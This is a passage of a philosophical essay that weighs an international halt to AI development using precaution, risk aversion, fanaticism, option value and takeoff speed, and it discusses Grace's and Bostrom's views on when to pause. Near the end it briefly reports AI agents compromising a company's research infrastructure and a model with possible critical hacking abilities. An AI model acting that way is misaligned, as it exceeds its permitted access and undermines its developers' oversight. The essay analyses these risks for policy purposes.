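Taleb and colleagues limit their precautionary principle to certain kinds of problem so that it doesn't rule out every innovation. They apply it to genetically modified crops, which farmers have since planted very widely without anything close to ruin. This suggests some care in deciding which technologies the principle covers, though it doesn't refute an argument about small chances.

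### Catastrophe on both sides

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the strong principle "leads in no direction at all", because every policy carries risks, including doing nothing. Under the strong principle, governments may not let AI development continue, because it might end in catastrophe and nobody can prove otherwise. But they may not order a halt either, because enforcing it might start a war, or a pandemic might kill people whom better AI would have saved. A shorter pause has its own risks, so the principle, applied consistently, would forbid every option.

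Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they consider only some of the risks. They mind losses more than they value equal gains, assume nature is benign, and neglect the side effects of regulation. These biases could well affect opinions about AI, since it is easier to imagine a machine killing someone than a patient dying for lack of a drug that nobody invented, but they don't show that the fear of AI is mistaken.

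The philosopher Neil Manson objects to precautionary principles that disregard probability altogether. If the possibility of catastrophe is enough to ban an activity, it is also enough to ban the precaution, which might lead to catastrophe by some route nobody has thought of. Manson compares this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible punishment for disbelief is so terrible. The wager faces the same objection, because God might instead punish people who choose their beliefs to avoid harm.

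Minimax regret fails in the same way. If the table includes a fourth case, in which the halt causes a disaster as bad as extinction and AI would have been safe, the largest regret from halting rises to 1, compared with 0.99 from continuing. The rule then favors continuing, however improbable the fourth case is.

Supporters of precaution can reply that only realistic threats count. This reply works against Manson's appeal to unknown routes to disaster, but less well against the risk of a war over enforcement, because MIRI's draft treaty allows military strikes as a last resort. If the dangers of a halt are realistic, precaution still gives reasons both for and against halting.

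Daniel Steel, another philosopher, has a better reply. Steel asks governments to choose a safety target and then the lowest standard of evidence that gives consistent advice, meaning that the principle must not forbid the very precaution it recommends. Suppose they want to avoid any catastrophe comparable to extinction:

- If they act on every threat that nobody can rule out, they must forbid both continuing and halting, so the standard is too low.
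- If they act on threats with a credible mechanism, they may still have to forbid both, since a war over enforcement has one.
- If they act only on threats that most experts rate at 5% or more, AI might qualify and the halt might not. They could then consistently take precautions against AI.

This does prevent paralysis, but governments need rough probabilities for both dangers, which the precautionary principle was supposed to make unnecessary. Steel also requires them to choose the least burdensome of the measures that the principle consistently supports. An advocate of a halt would therefore have to show that licensing, a short pause or an off switch would not meet the target. The economist Alan Randall adds that governments can accept weaker evidence of a threat if they will learn more about it by taking the precaution. This only partly supports a halt, because researchers would gain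 time but could not study more capable models.

Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, discusses a more technical objection from Martin Peterson, who argues that the precautionary principle becomes incoherent as a decision rule once stated precisely. One problem is that if governments must always choose the option with the lower chance of catastrophe, no benefit can justify even the slightest increase in that chance. Yet people regularly accept such trades, for instance when they allow air travel that could spread a pandemic.

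Sunstein still wants governments to take catastrophes seriously, and *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) proposes two narrower principles. When a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know its size or likelihood, they should pay to keep open the option of preventing it later. For AI, that could mean building an off switch, if there would be time to use it. When an outcome could be catastrophic, regulators should take special precautions against the worst case, partly because people underrate the expected value of enormous losses and partly because probabilities may be unavailable.

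Sunstein's *Maximin* (2020) calls the maximin rule generally "a terrible idea" for regulation but allows exceptions. Officials might use it if the worst case is fairly likely, or if it is unlikely but bad enough to matter in a cost-benefit analysis. Expected value already covers both situations. The other exceptions are "fat tails", where very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones, and cases in which nobody can assign probabilities. Someone who wants a halt clearly needs maximin, rather than a careful expected-value calculation, only in the last case.

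### Risk aversion

A risk-averse person gives up some expected value to avoid a bad outcome, as homeowners do when they buy insurance that costs more than it pays out on average. Expected-value reasoning already accounts for some risk aversion if it measures outcomes in well-being instead of dollars. Losing your last $1,000 hurts more than losing $1,000 when you have plenty left, so measuring well-being gives large losses more weight. A scale on which extinction is 100 times as bad as delay may already include that extra weight, in which case adding it again would count it twice. But a government could also be risk-averse in a stronger sense, giving catastrophes more weight than they have in a calculation of expected well-being.

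Suppose continuing carries a 2% chance of extinction, and a halt would remove that chance but guarantee a loss of 0.03, on a scale where extinction is a loss of 1. Continuing has the smaller expected loss, 0.02. A government that gives catastrophes double weight would put that loss at 0.04 and order the halt.

Suppose instead that the loss from delay is only 0.015 but the halt has a 1.5% chance of causing an equally bad catastrophe. The expected loss from halting is still 0.03, but counting catastrophes double raises it to 0.045, so the same government would continue. It would prefer the halt only if it counted catastrophes more than three times. If a halt were as likely as AI to end in catastrophe, no amount of risk aversion would lead the government to prefer it. An advocate of a halt can therefore appeal to risk aversion only if the halt's worst case is milder than extinction, or at least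 less likely.

### Precaution in international law

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already requires states to regulate AI because of the risk of extinction. They argue that the precautionary principle is now a general principle of international law, no longer limited to the environment, and they note that treaties on chemicals and biotechnology have extended it to public health. In their view, AI meets the usual threshold of a threat of "serious or irreversible damage" because so many AI experts are alarmed. They compare waiting for proof with the position of small island states in the 1991 climate negotiations, where the states' representative said, "The proof, we fear, will kill us."

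Druzin and colleagues ground the duty partly in the human right to life and partly in rulings on due diligence, the care a state must take to prevent harm. In 2011, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that states sponsoring seabed mining must act on "plausible indications of potential risks", even where the scientific evidence is insufficient. In an earlier case about a nuclear fuel plant, the tribunal had told Ireland and the United Kingdom that prudence required them to exchange information and cooperate. Druzin and colleagues infer that states should also cooperate on AI.

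Some of the authorities that Druzin and colleagues cite show that the legal foundations are less secure than this suggests. A World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognized precaution as a general or customary principle, and the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst wrote in 2007 that it applied only to the environment. In 2010, the International Court of Justice declined to read a precautionary approach in a river treaty as reversing the burden of proof. Druzin and colleagues want AI developers to bear that burden before they put products on the market, but they concede that this reading lacks sufficient international support.

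Even if Druzin and colleagues are right about the law, a duty to regulate AI would not require states to halt its development. States could fulfil the duty with safety assessments and shared information, and a rule about marketing wouldn't stop a company from training a dangerous model in private. The Rio principle also calls for cost-effective measures. Druzin and colleagues distinguish this from a full cost-benefit analysis, because regulators need to show only that they have chosen the least costly way to achieve safety, not that the benefits exceed the costs. A halt would qualify if no less costly measure could make AI safe enough.

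The law may be more useful to a government that has already decided to restrict AI. In a 2001 dispute over asbestos, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body ruled that a state setting health policy may rely in good faith on qualified scientists who hold a minority view. A country that banned imports of advanced AI could cite that ruling in its defense, but it would still have to meet its other trade obligations.

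## Small probabilities, enormous stakes and the charge of fanaticism

Precautionary rules that ignore probability are of little use if a halt also risks disaster, so advocates of a halt usually have to return to expected value. But expected value has a well-known problem, because a large enough loss can outweigh everything else even if it will almost certainly never happen. Extinction is about as large a loss as anyone can name, so a critic could suspect that the argument would favor a halt however small the danger from AI was.

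### Fanaticism and Pascal's mugging

Fanaticism, in the technical sense, is the view that any tiny chance of a large enough gain or loss outweighs any certain moderate one. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* defines it more exactly as the claim that, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value *v*, there is some finite value *V* so large that getting *V* with probability ε, and otherwise nothing, is better than getting *v* for certain. In the version for losses, people should accept any finite loss to avoid a small chance of a large enough one.

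A fanatic can't dismiss any risk for being too improbable. Someone who pays to remove a one-in-a-million risk of death isn't necessarily a fanatic, because she might still ignore a one-in-a-trillion risk whatever was at stake. *Tiny probabilities of great value* gives the example of people who already live in a utopia. If fanaticism is true, they would do better to exchange it for a tiny chance of a sufficiently superior one.

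*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) illustrates the problem with a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him the next day with a large profit. Pascal guesses that the man has a 1 in 1,000 chance of keeping his word, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the wallet's contents. Pascal refuses because he doubts that the mugger has that much money.

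The mugger then claims to have magical powers. Pascal puts the chance that this is true, and that the mugger will deliver whatever he promises, at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. The trade therefore gives Pascal an expected 100 happy days in exchange for one. Pascal maximizes expected value and puts no limit on the value of extra days, so he hands over the wallet.

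Pascal's wager involves an infinite reward, but the mugger offers only finite ones, so Pascal can't escape by doubting that infinite values make sense. A lower fixed probability wouldn't have saved him either, since the mugger could have promised more. Pascal was right at first to lower his estimate as the promise grew. If he made a mistake, it was later agreeing to a probability that stayed the same however much the mugger promised.

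In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2021), the mugger is in a pub and wants a pint. The mugger appeals to plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and to realistic, extremely low estimates of the chance that an everyday act could affect it. Because this version doesn't depend on magic, it is uncomfortably close to some arguments about extinction.

### The trilemma

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that rejecting fanaticism has consequences that are hard to accept. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. He then offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on.

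| Trades accepted | Happy years on the ticket | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 2,300 | 10²³⁰⁰ | about 10% |
| 4,600 | 10⁴⁶⁰⁰ | about 1% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

The paradox has three steps:

1. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by only a thousandth, so each ticket is better than the one before.
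2. If A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Philosophers call this transitivity.
3. The last ticket is therefore better than the first, although anyone who holds it will almost certainly die that night.

The devil could start from any finite prize and continue down to any probability above zero, so anyone who accepts the first two steps in general must also accept fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. The alternatives are to deny transitivity or to hold that some trade is not worth making, however large the new prize. They call the second alternative timidity.

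Few people want to give up transitivity. Someone who preferred A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a little for each exchange and end up with the option she started with and less money.

Timidity can require odd choices even when the probabilities aren't tiny, though it sounds more sensible. Beckstead and Thomas start with a machine that has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. A timid person might hold that no number of lives would justify lowering that chance to 9.9%. Beckstead and Thomas then alter the machine so that when it runs, it saves 10,000 people, except that one time in a hundred it malfunctions and saves 999. That is surely an improvement. They repeat the change, each time saving ten times as many people in a normal run and one fewer in a malfunction. After 1,000 improvements, a malfunction saves nobody, and the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number of people. The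 timid person must still judge it no better than the original machine.

Fanaticism has its own paradoxes. A fanatic must consider some gambles with an endless series of ever larger and less likely prizes better than any prize they offer, so whatever she won, she would rather exchange it for a new ticket. Beckstead and Thomas also show that, on weak assumptions, a fanatic must prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite good, so she can't reject Pascal's wager merely because the chance is tiny.

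### Wilkinson's defence

Wilkinson thinks fanaticism is the least bad option, at least for moral decisions. In his main example, a donor can spend $2,000 to prevent one death from malaria for certain, or she can fund research into running minds on positronium, an exotic form of matter, in the very distant future. The research has a minute chance of leading to infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson admits that his own intuition favors saving the life, but he argues that people's intuitions about small probabilities are bad. In one experiment he cites, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. In another, jurors were as ready to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. These results are good evidence that people neglect risks they shouldn't, but much weaker evidence about how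 to treat a chance of 1 in 10²⁰.

His stronger arguments concern consistency. Suppose someone would pass up saving one life for certain to take a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a large enough number, but would never pass up saving 1,000 lives for certain to take the same chance of saving any number. If the numbers of lives in a choice where she accepts the gamble are all multiplied by 1,000, she has to reject it, although the structure of the choice is the same. She could avoid this by refusing to give up even the smallest certain good for such a chance. But then, somewhere between one in a billion and certainty, there must be two almost identical probabilities for which she considers an astronomical benefit at the lower one no better than a trivial benefit at the higher one.

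Wilkinson also adapts an old objection about ancient Egypt to argue against rejecting fanaticism. The total value of an outcome includes everything that has ever happened. If a person's attitude to risk varies with that total, whether she should choose a safe or a risky option can depend on how well the Egyptians lived, which neither option affects. Under some ways of rejecting fanaticism, a person may also decline to rank two options the way she knows she would if she learned more. In a later paper, *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson defends the Egyptian argument against objections from the philosophers Jeffrey Russell and Zachary Goodsell.

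### Ignoring tiny probabilities and limiting value

Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, proposes that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Pascal would then refuse to give the mugger his wallet. One of Monton's reasons is that people live only once. Someone who could repeat a long shot endlessly would eventually average its expected winnings, but nobody lives long enough to do that when the chance of winning is 1 in 10 quadrillion.

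The main difficulty with ignoring small probabilities is that a probability depends on how finely people divide up the possibilities, as Barrington (2022) points out in *Deontological decision theory*. A 1% chance of extinction from AI could consist of 10,000 different scenarios, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Someone who ignored everything below one in 100,000 would ignore each scenario and so, absurdly, the whole 1%. Barrington adds that people who ignore small risks also become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one.

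Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version. It ranks all possible outcomes from worst to best and, except to break ties, disregards only those at each extreme, up to some fixed total probability. All extinction scenarios would then count together. But the cutoff is still arbitrary. Creating one good life with a probability just above the cutoff would be at least as good as creating 10⁸⁰ such lives with a probability a trillionth of a percent below it.

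The other standard proposal is that value has an upper limit. If nothing could be worth more to Pascal than a million happy days, the mugger's offer is worth at most a ten-billionth of a day. This proposal runs into difficulty near the limit. Suppose a coin toss brings an hour of misery on tails and 10¹⁰ years of happy life on heads, which is already close to the limit. Extending the prize to 10⁸⁰ years would not justify adding a single second to the misery. A limit on how bad things can get is even harder to accept, because beyond some point additional suffering would hardly count.

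In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) concludes that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and excludes only the most sweeping forms of fanaticism and anti-fanaticism. That seems about right, because every option has serious drawbacks. If so, advocates of a halt can't insist that every rational person must follow expected value down to the tiniest probabilities, and their case would be weak if it depended on that claim.

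### Three versions of the case for a halt

Whether the argument needs that depends on how likely a catastrophe is and whose lives count. In the examples that follow, catastrophe means extinction.

Suppose the chance that AI kills everyone is 10%, a halt would remove half of it, and only the 8 billion people now alive count. The halt would save 400 million lives in expectation. No plausible rule for ignoring small probabilities would apply to 10%. In the devil's sequence, the ticket still has a 10% chance of working after 2,300 of the 50,000 trades. Objections that the halt wouldn't work or that the losses from delay would be too great are ordinary disagreements about benefits and drawbacks.

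If the chance is 1%, the same halt would save 40 million lives in expectation, equal to about eight months of deaths from all causes at the current rate. On the scale of the worked example, the halt would avert a loss of 0.005 but cause a loss of 0.01 through delay. It would therefore not be worthwhile, even though a 1% chance is large enough to matter. An advocate could reverse the result by counting future generations, which would make extinction far more than 100 times as bad as delay. The stakes would then be enormous, but the probability would still be ordinary. Kokotajlo (2018) observes in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities* that it is hard to find a view that undermines the case for mainstream efforts to protect the long-term future without also undermining the case for seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors.

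The 1% figure needs support. *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a post on the blog Reflective Altruism, criticizes what it calls the "nontrivial probability gambit", in which someone gives a doubtful claim a probability such as 1%, without much new evidence, and then points to the stakes. The post is about the hypothesis that humanity is passing through a temporary period of unusual danger, but the same criticism would apply to anyone who said, without giving evidence, that AI must have at least a 1% chance of killing everyone.

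When the chance of extinction is minute, the argument's conclusion can depend on how many future lives are counted. If a halt would remove a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction, it would save eight of the people now alive in expectation. If it also caused 50,000 deaths by delaying new medicines, it would clearly be a mistake. But if extinction would also prevent 100 trillion future lives, the expected saving rises to about 100,000 lives, and the halt looks worthwhile. If a critic showed that the chance was a thousand times smaller, the advocate could restore the conclusion by assuming a thousand times as many future people, much as the mugger raises his offer.

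Someone could accept this argument at a probability of one in a billion and reject it at anything lower. But an advocate who thinks any chance of extinction, however small, justifies a halt is a fanatic in Wilkinson's sense. Kokotajlo thinks it would be naive, amid so much controversy, to say that preventing extinction should come before everything else even if the chance of success were one in a quadrillion.

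None of the main advocates of a halt relies on such small odds. Yudkowsky and Soares expect catastrophe, and Shapira puts the chance of failure at 50%. The charge of fanaticism is a danger for careless appeals to takeoff speed. "Nobody can rule out a fast takeoff" would be true whether the chance were 30% or one in a trillion. In the worked example, a halt is worthwhile only if the chance of a fast takeoff is at least about 2.6%. Someone who argues only that a fast takeoff is possible, without giving a reason to think it is at least that likely, has to rely on the size of the stakes alone.

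Kowalczyk, in *Saving Fanaticism*, gives a reason to take even tiny chances seriously when they concern people who already exist. A captain can either rescue one person from a small island for certain or try to rescue four from a large island, with a one-in-three chance of reaching it. Suppose the captain doesn't know which of the five people is on the small island. Heading there gives each of them a 3 in 15 chance of survival, while heading for the large island gives each a 4 in 15 chance, so all five should want the captain to try for the large island. Kowalczyk argues that the captain should make the same choice even when he knows who is where, since it doesn't matter who survives. The same reasoning applies however small the chance of reaching the large island, provided enough people live there.

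A halt that removed a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would likewise raise everyone's chance of survival by one in a million. If the delay killed 5,000 people, and everyone was equally likely to be among them, each person's risk of dying from it would be 1 in 1.6 million, so everyone would be safer with the halt. In reality the victims of delay would mostly be old or ill, so Kowalczyk's argument requires that every death count equally.

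This is fanaticism about rescues, but it can't justify unlimited sacrifices if the advocate counts only present lives. With 8 billion people alive, removing a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is worth at most 8,000 lives. The mugger's method of inventing ever larger stakes doesn't work here, because the stakes can't exceed the number of people now alive.

### One person's chance of making a difference

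Even if the chance of catastrophe is 10%, a person's decision about how to act should depend on the chance that her own act will change the outcome. Suppose a worldwide halt would remove five percentage points of extinction risk. If the American government could raise the chance of a halt by 20 percentage points by proposing a treaty, it would lower the risk by one point, which makes its choice an ordinary decision about a serious danger. An activist who could raise the chance of a halt by one in 10 million would lower the risk by one in 200 million, which is a very long shot.

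The activist's contribution still saves 40 present lives in expectation. Wilkinson cites a 2020 estimate that the Against Malaria Foundation prevented the death of a young child for about every $3,710 it received. At that rate, the activist would do as much expected good as someone who donated about $150,000 to the charity, without counting anyone in future generations. However, the comparison depends on the assumed probability of one in 10 million, which nobody can measure, and she will almost certainly make no difference.

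The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* entry compares such causes to voting, which people don't usually regard as a mugging even though a single vote hardly ever decides an election. The comparison is good because the outcome itself isn't improbable in either case. A candidate may have a 50% chance of winning and extinction a 10% chance of happening, but one person makes only a tiny difference to either chance. A rule for ignoring improbable outcomes therefore wouldn't excuse the activist from acting. She would need a rule for ignoring small differences in probability, which can be disastrous when many people follow it. If a million people each accepted some benefit that added an independent one-in-a-million chance of extinction, the total chance would be about 63%. Tarsney also shows that, on very weak assumptions, a general rule of this kind leads to circular preferences.

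It may be more sensible to add up small chances that belong together. If each of 30,000 car journeys carries a one-in-three-million chance of a fatal crash, a driver faces a lifetime risk of about 1%. She has good reason to wear a seatbelt on every journey, even if she would ignore a single risk of one in three million. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* defends wearing seatbelts in this way but denies that the seatbelt case justifies arbitrary sacrifices for one-in-a-million chances of a very large payoff.

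The same reasoning can apply to a movement. If 100,000 activists together raised the chance of a halt by one percentage point, they would lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 2,000. That reduction is small, but governments and engineers take risks of that size seriously. Each activist could reasonably see her work as a share of the whole. This wouldn't be reasonable if she were campaigning alone, or if the movement were already so large that another member would add nothing.

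Wilkinson uses a different kind of pooling to answer Monton's point that people live only once. Countless people make moral decisions, so if all of them maximize expected value, their long shots will succeed often enough for the world as a whole to benefit. This works for many independent gambles, such as separate research projects, but much less well for extinction, because everyone is betting on the same event. The activists' efforts can add up to a larger chance of success, but humanity can go extinct only once, so their results can't average out over many cases.

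### The mirror objection

Critics can also raise Manson's objection to precaution against the expected-value argument. If a small chance of ruin is a reason not to continue AI development, then a small chance that halting leads to ruin must be a reason not to halt. Philosophers call this the "many gods" reply when it is made to Pascal's wager. Pascal could likewise answer the mugger by imagining a rival magician who would reward him just as generously for keeping his wallet.

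Let *a* be the chance that a halt prevents extinction, *b* the chance that it causes an equally bad loss, *S* the size of that loss, and *c* the cost of delay. A halt is worthwhile if

(*a* − *b*) × *S* > *c*.

When *a* and *b* are equal, the dangers cancel and only the loss from delay remains, so it is better to continue. The two are equal when people have no more reason to expect one danger than the other. For instance, a halt would change who meets whom and which children are born, and one of those children might grow up to start a catastrophic war, but so might a child born only if AI development continues.

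The extinction risks from AI and from a halt don't cancel merely because both are possible. If a halt would remove five percentage points of extinction risk and add half a point, it would lower the total risk by 4.5 points. Advocates of a halt can therefore answer the objection that a halt might also cause extinction when they have much better evidence for the danger from AI. Critics can still defend the objection by showing that a halt is about as dangerous as AI.

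A fanatic is in a more awkward position, because even a tiny difference between *a* and *b* can decide the matter for her. If *a* exceeded *b* by one part in a trillion trillion, a large enough *S* would still justify a halt, and if *b* exceeded *a* by the same amount, a large enough *S* would rule out a halt. Bostrom's mugger exploits this when he says that his word must count for at least a little. Someone who isn't a fanatic can ignore such a small difference.

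People often have evidence on both sides of a question but can't tell which side is stronger. A halt would give safety researchers more time, but it would also give governments powerful new means of control, and both could affect humanity's long-term prospects. The philosopher Hilary Greaves calls this complex cluelessness. Unlike in the case of the unborn warmonger, it would be wrong to treat the two sides as equal, because there are specific reasons on each side and nobody knows that they balance.

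One response is to use ranges of probability. Kowalczyk describes a popular rule under which one option is better than another only if it is better for every probability consistent with the evidence. If a halt would prevent between three and five percentage points of extinction risk and cause at most one, it is better by at least two points, and still better after subtracting 0.01 for the delay. If it would prevent between 0.1 and five points and cause up to one, the rule ranks neither option above the other. Cluelessness therefore doesn't defeat every argument for a halt, but it is a serious problem for arguments that depend on a small net reduction in risk.

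Errors in estimating probabilities matter most when the probabilities are minute. In another of Kowalczyk's examples, a reliable expert reports a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives. An error of just 1 in 100 quadrillion in either direction would put the expected number of lives saved anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25, so the donor can't tell whether the gamble is better than saving one life for certain. A one-in-a-billion benefit from a halt is even harder to establish, since a slight error about the dangers of halting could turn it into a net harm. Counting trillions of future people doesn't help, because it multiplies the possible harm as much as the possible benefit.

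## Takeoff speed and the chance of halting later

Most people who oppose an immediate halt would rather continue development for now and halt if AI starts to look dangerous. If the warning came early enough and governments acted on it, this policy would avoid most of the delay and still avert the catastrophe. The worked example made an immediate halt look better than it should, because it compared the halt only with continuing regardless and left out the strongest alternative, halting on a warning. Whether it is better to halt now or wait for a warning depends heavily on takeoff speed.

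### Option value and the irreversibility effect

Option value is the worth of keeping a choice open until people know more. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed it in a paper about developing wild land, and Claude Henry independently reached much the same result that year.

Suppose a valley is worth 20 to a county as the site of a dam. Left wild, it is equally likely to be worth 0 or 30, depending on whether a rare fish lives there. If the county had to choose now, the dam would be better, since 20 is more than the average of 15. But biologists could find out in a year whether the fish is there, and the delay would lower the dam's value by 2. If the county waits, it is equally likely to end up with a dam worth 18 or a wild valley worth 30. The average is 24, so waiting is better than building now.

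If the county preserves the valley, it can still build the dam later, but it can't undo the flooding. People who expect to learn more therefore have an extra reason to choose the act they can reverse, which economists call the irreversibility effect. The effect depends on that learning. If nobody were going to look for the fish, the county would lose 2 by waiting and gain nothing.

Extinction is irreversible and a halt is reversible, at least on paper, which seems to favor halting. Opponents of a halt can use the same reasoning, though. Researchers learn about dangerous AI partly by building and testing it, so a halt would slow the learning that makes waiting worthwhile. If takeoff is slow, governments that continue this year can also still halt next year, but in a fast takeoff that option could disappear before anyone noticed.

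In a 2003 review of the economics of precaution, Christian Gollier and Nicolas Treich found that the prospect of learning doesn't always favor caution. Someone who expects better information may reasonably take more risk now, because she expects to be able to correct course later. Whether she should take more or less risk depends on her attitude to risk and on what she can reverse.

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who wrote *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* with Scher) objects on more basic grounds that every act is irreversible in some sense, and that large changes are just harder to reverse than small ones. Barnett therefore thinks the argument amounts to a rule for delaying large changes. Following that rule in the past would have delayed the industrial revolution and much social and moral progress.

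One reply is that we know only in hindsight that the industrial revolution went well, and caution might have been right at the time. I find another reply stronger.

People in 1780 could have learned very little about industrial society by waiting, and they had no serious reason to think that steam engines would kill everyone. Barnett's objection defeats a general preference for delay, but advocates of a halt need only claim that waiting would teach people something useful about a specific and credible danger. Even a small lesson could be enough, because if the future is long and future people count fully, raising the chance of a very good future by two percentage points is worth more than reaching it ten years sooner.

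### Halting on a warning in the worked example

The worked example assumes a 30% chance of fast takeoff, a risk of 40% if takeoff is fast and 1% if it is slow, and a loss of 0.01 from delay. Another policy to consider in this example is to continue and halt if there is a warning.

The most favorable assumption for this policy is that warnings always suffice in a slow takeoff, so governments avert the same half of the risk as they would by halting immediately. In a fast takeoff, *q* is the chance that a warning comes and governments halt in time. If they do, the outcome is the same as under an immediate halt. If they don't, they face the full 40% risk.

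| Policy | Expected loss if takeoff is slow | Expected loss if takeoff is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Halt now | 0.005 + 0.01 = 0.015 | 0.2 + 0.01 = 0.21 |
| Halt on a warning, in time | 0.005 | 0.21 |
| Halt on a warning, too late | (assumed not to happen) | 0.4 |

The break-even value of *q* takes three steps:

1. Waiting saves 0.01 if takeoff is slow. That has a 70% chance, so the expected saving is 0.007.
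2. A missed warning in a fast takeoff adds 0.4 − 0.21 = 0.19 to the loss. The chance of this is 0.3 × (1 − *q*), so the expected extra loss is 0.057 × (1 − *q*).
3. The policies are equally good when 0.057 × (1 − *q*) = 0.007, which makes 1 − *q* about 0.12 and *q* about 0.88.

Halting now is therefore better unless the chance of a timely warning and halt in a fast takeoff is at least about 88%. That threshold is hard to meet, because a sign of danger has to appear early enough, people in power have to believe it, and they have to stop the work in time. Even if each step had a 90% chance of succeeding once the previous one had, the chance of all three would be only 73%.

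The requirement is much weaker for people who think a fast takeoff is unlikely:

| Chance of fast takeoff | Chance of a timely warning and halt needed to justify waiting |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 30% | 88% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 5% | 0% |

With a 5% chance of fast takeoff, halting now still has a better expected value than continuing regardless, but halting on a warning is at least as good as halting now even if warnings never work in a fast takeoff. Someone can therefore agree that halting now is better than continuing regardless and still reject an immediate halt. With a 30% chance of fast takeoff, a warning must have an 88% chance of working in a fast takeoff for waiting to be as good as halting now. Tripling the loss from delay to 0.03 lowers the required chance to 59%, and a loss of 0.06 lowers it to zero.

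But the assumption about slow takeoff is generous. If governments accepted the 1% risk under slow takeoff, the required chance would rise to about 94%.

### Grace's case for an early pause

Katja Grace, who founded the research project AI Impacts, argued in 2026 for pausing as soon as possible, in answer to people who want to pause later. They tend to think that a later pause would give safety researchers better AI to work with, that the world will tolerate only a few months of pausing and shouldn't use them up early, that the public would turn against AI safety if a pause looked unnecessary, and that present models aren't dangerous.

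Grace doubts all of this. Nobody can stop AI development at the exact moment it becomes necessary, because stopping takes time. A pause now would make another one easier, since people would have set up the means to pause and seen that they work, and nobody should want to try this for the first time when everything depends on it. Many people dislike AI but believe its progress is inevitable, so they might become more active if they saw institutions stop it. Some models also seem somewhat dangerous already, and Grace thinks that anyone who waits to be confident of the danger will start far too late.

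The idea that AI development can be paused for only a few months in total makes sense for a company acting alone. It can pause without falling behind only for as long as it leads its rivals, so it should save that time for when it is most useful. A worldwide halt has no such limit, and Grace's argument is much stronger if the proposal is for a worldwide halt.

It is harder to judge whether an early halt would make a later one easier. Practice would help with inspections and monitoring equipment, but an early halt could also make a later one harder politically. Governments learned a lot about running lockdowns in 2020, but many people came to resent lockdowns, and a government might now find it harder to order another. An AI halt would disrupt daily life much less. Still, if nothing bad happened and the halt looked pointless, people might be less willing to support the next one. Bostrom also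 raises this danger.

Grace's point about the time needed to stop is the most convincing. Supporters of an international halt would have to persuade politicians, negotiate with rival countries and agree on how to check compliance, and treaties often take effect long after countries agree to them. A single government or company can act faster, but its response might be incomplete.

On 20 July 2026, for example, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026). It later restored the service with tighter restrictions, and it paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. On 7 August, OpenAI added further restrictions after early evidence that a model called Astra might have critical hacking abilities. Over the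 next week, the computing power researchers used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but they offset about 85% of that drop by moving work to other models.

So a company can react to a warning within days, at least when it finds the problem itself. That reaction may not reduce the computing power it uses for AI research by much. A halt triggered by a warning would have to cover every frontier model at once, under rules written beforehand.

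### Bostrom's case for a late pause

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) gives nearly the opposite advice to Grace's. He recommends hurrying to AGI and pausing only before deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". His models count only people who are already alive, and a long delay could mean that they die before superintelligence can extend their lives. The case for a late pause depends partly on this and partly on when safety research is most productive.

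Bostrom divides the research into phases:

| Phase | Period | Safety progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Before AGI exists | Moderate |
| 2a | The first weeks or months after AGI exists | Very rapid |
| 2b | Roughly the next year | Fast |
| 2c | The next several years | About as in phase 1 |
| 2d | Indefinitely afterwards | Very slow |

In phase 1, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which of their methods will work on AGI. Once AGI exists, they can examine the actual system, test it under controlled conditions, raise its abilities gradually and perhaps use it to speed up their own work. Bostrom expects this to produce a "safety windfall". Progress then slows as researchers use up the easier ideas.

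Suppose the risk is 20%, and a year of research removes 15% of that risk in phase 1 but 60% at the start of phase 2. A year's pause before AGI would lower the risk to 17%, while the same pause just after AGI would lower it to 8%, a reduction four times as large.

In Bostrom's calculations, the best pause in phase 2 often lasts months or a few years. If decision-makers can also change the length of phase 1, shortening it is often best. In one case, AGI would arrive after five years by default, but the best choice is to launch it after 1.3 years. This is almost the reverse of a halt, and it follows from the assumption that the most productive safety research can only be done once AGI exists.

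Bostrom also models how people might learn whether a system is safe. He assumes that when AGI arrives, its chance of causing catastrophe is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers run a new test each time they reduce the risk by another fifth, and the system's chance of failing the test equals its remaining risk. The decision-maker updates the probabilities after each result and chooses whether to launch or keep working.

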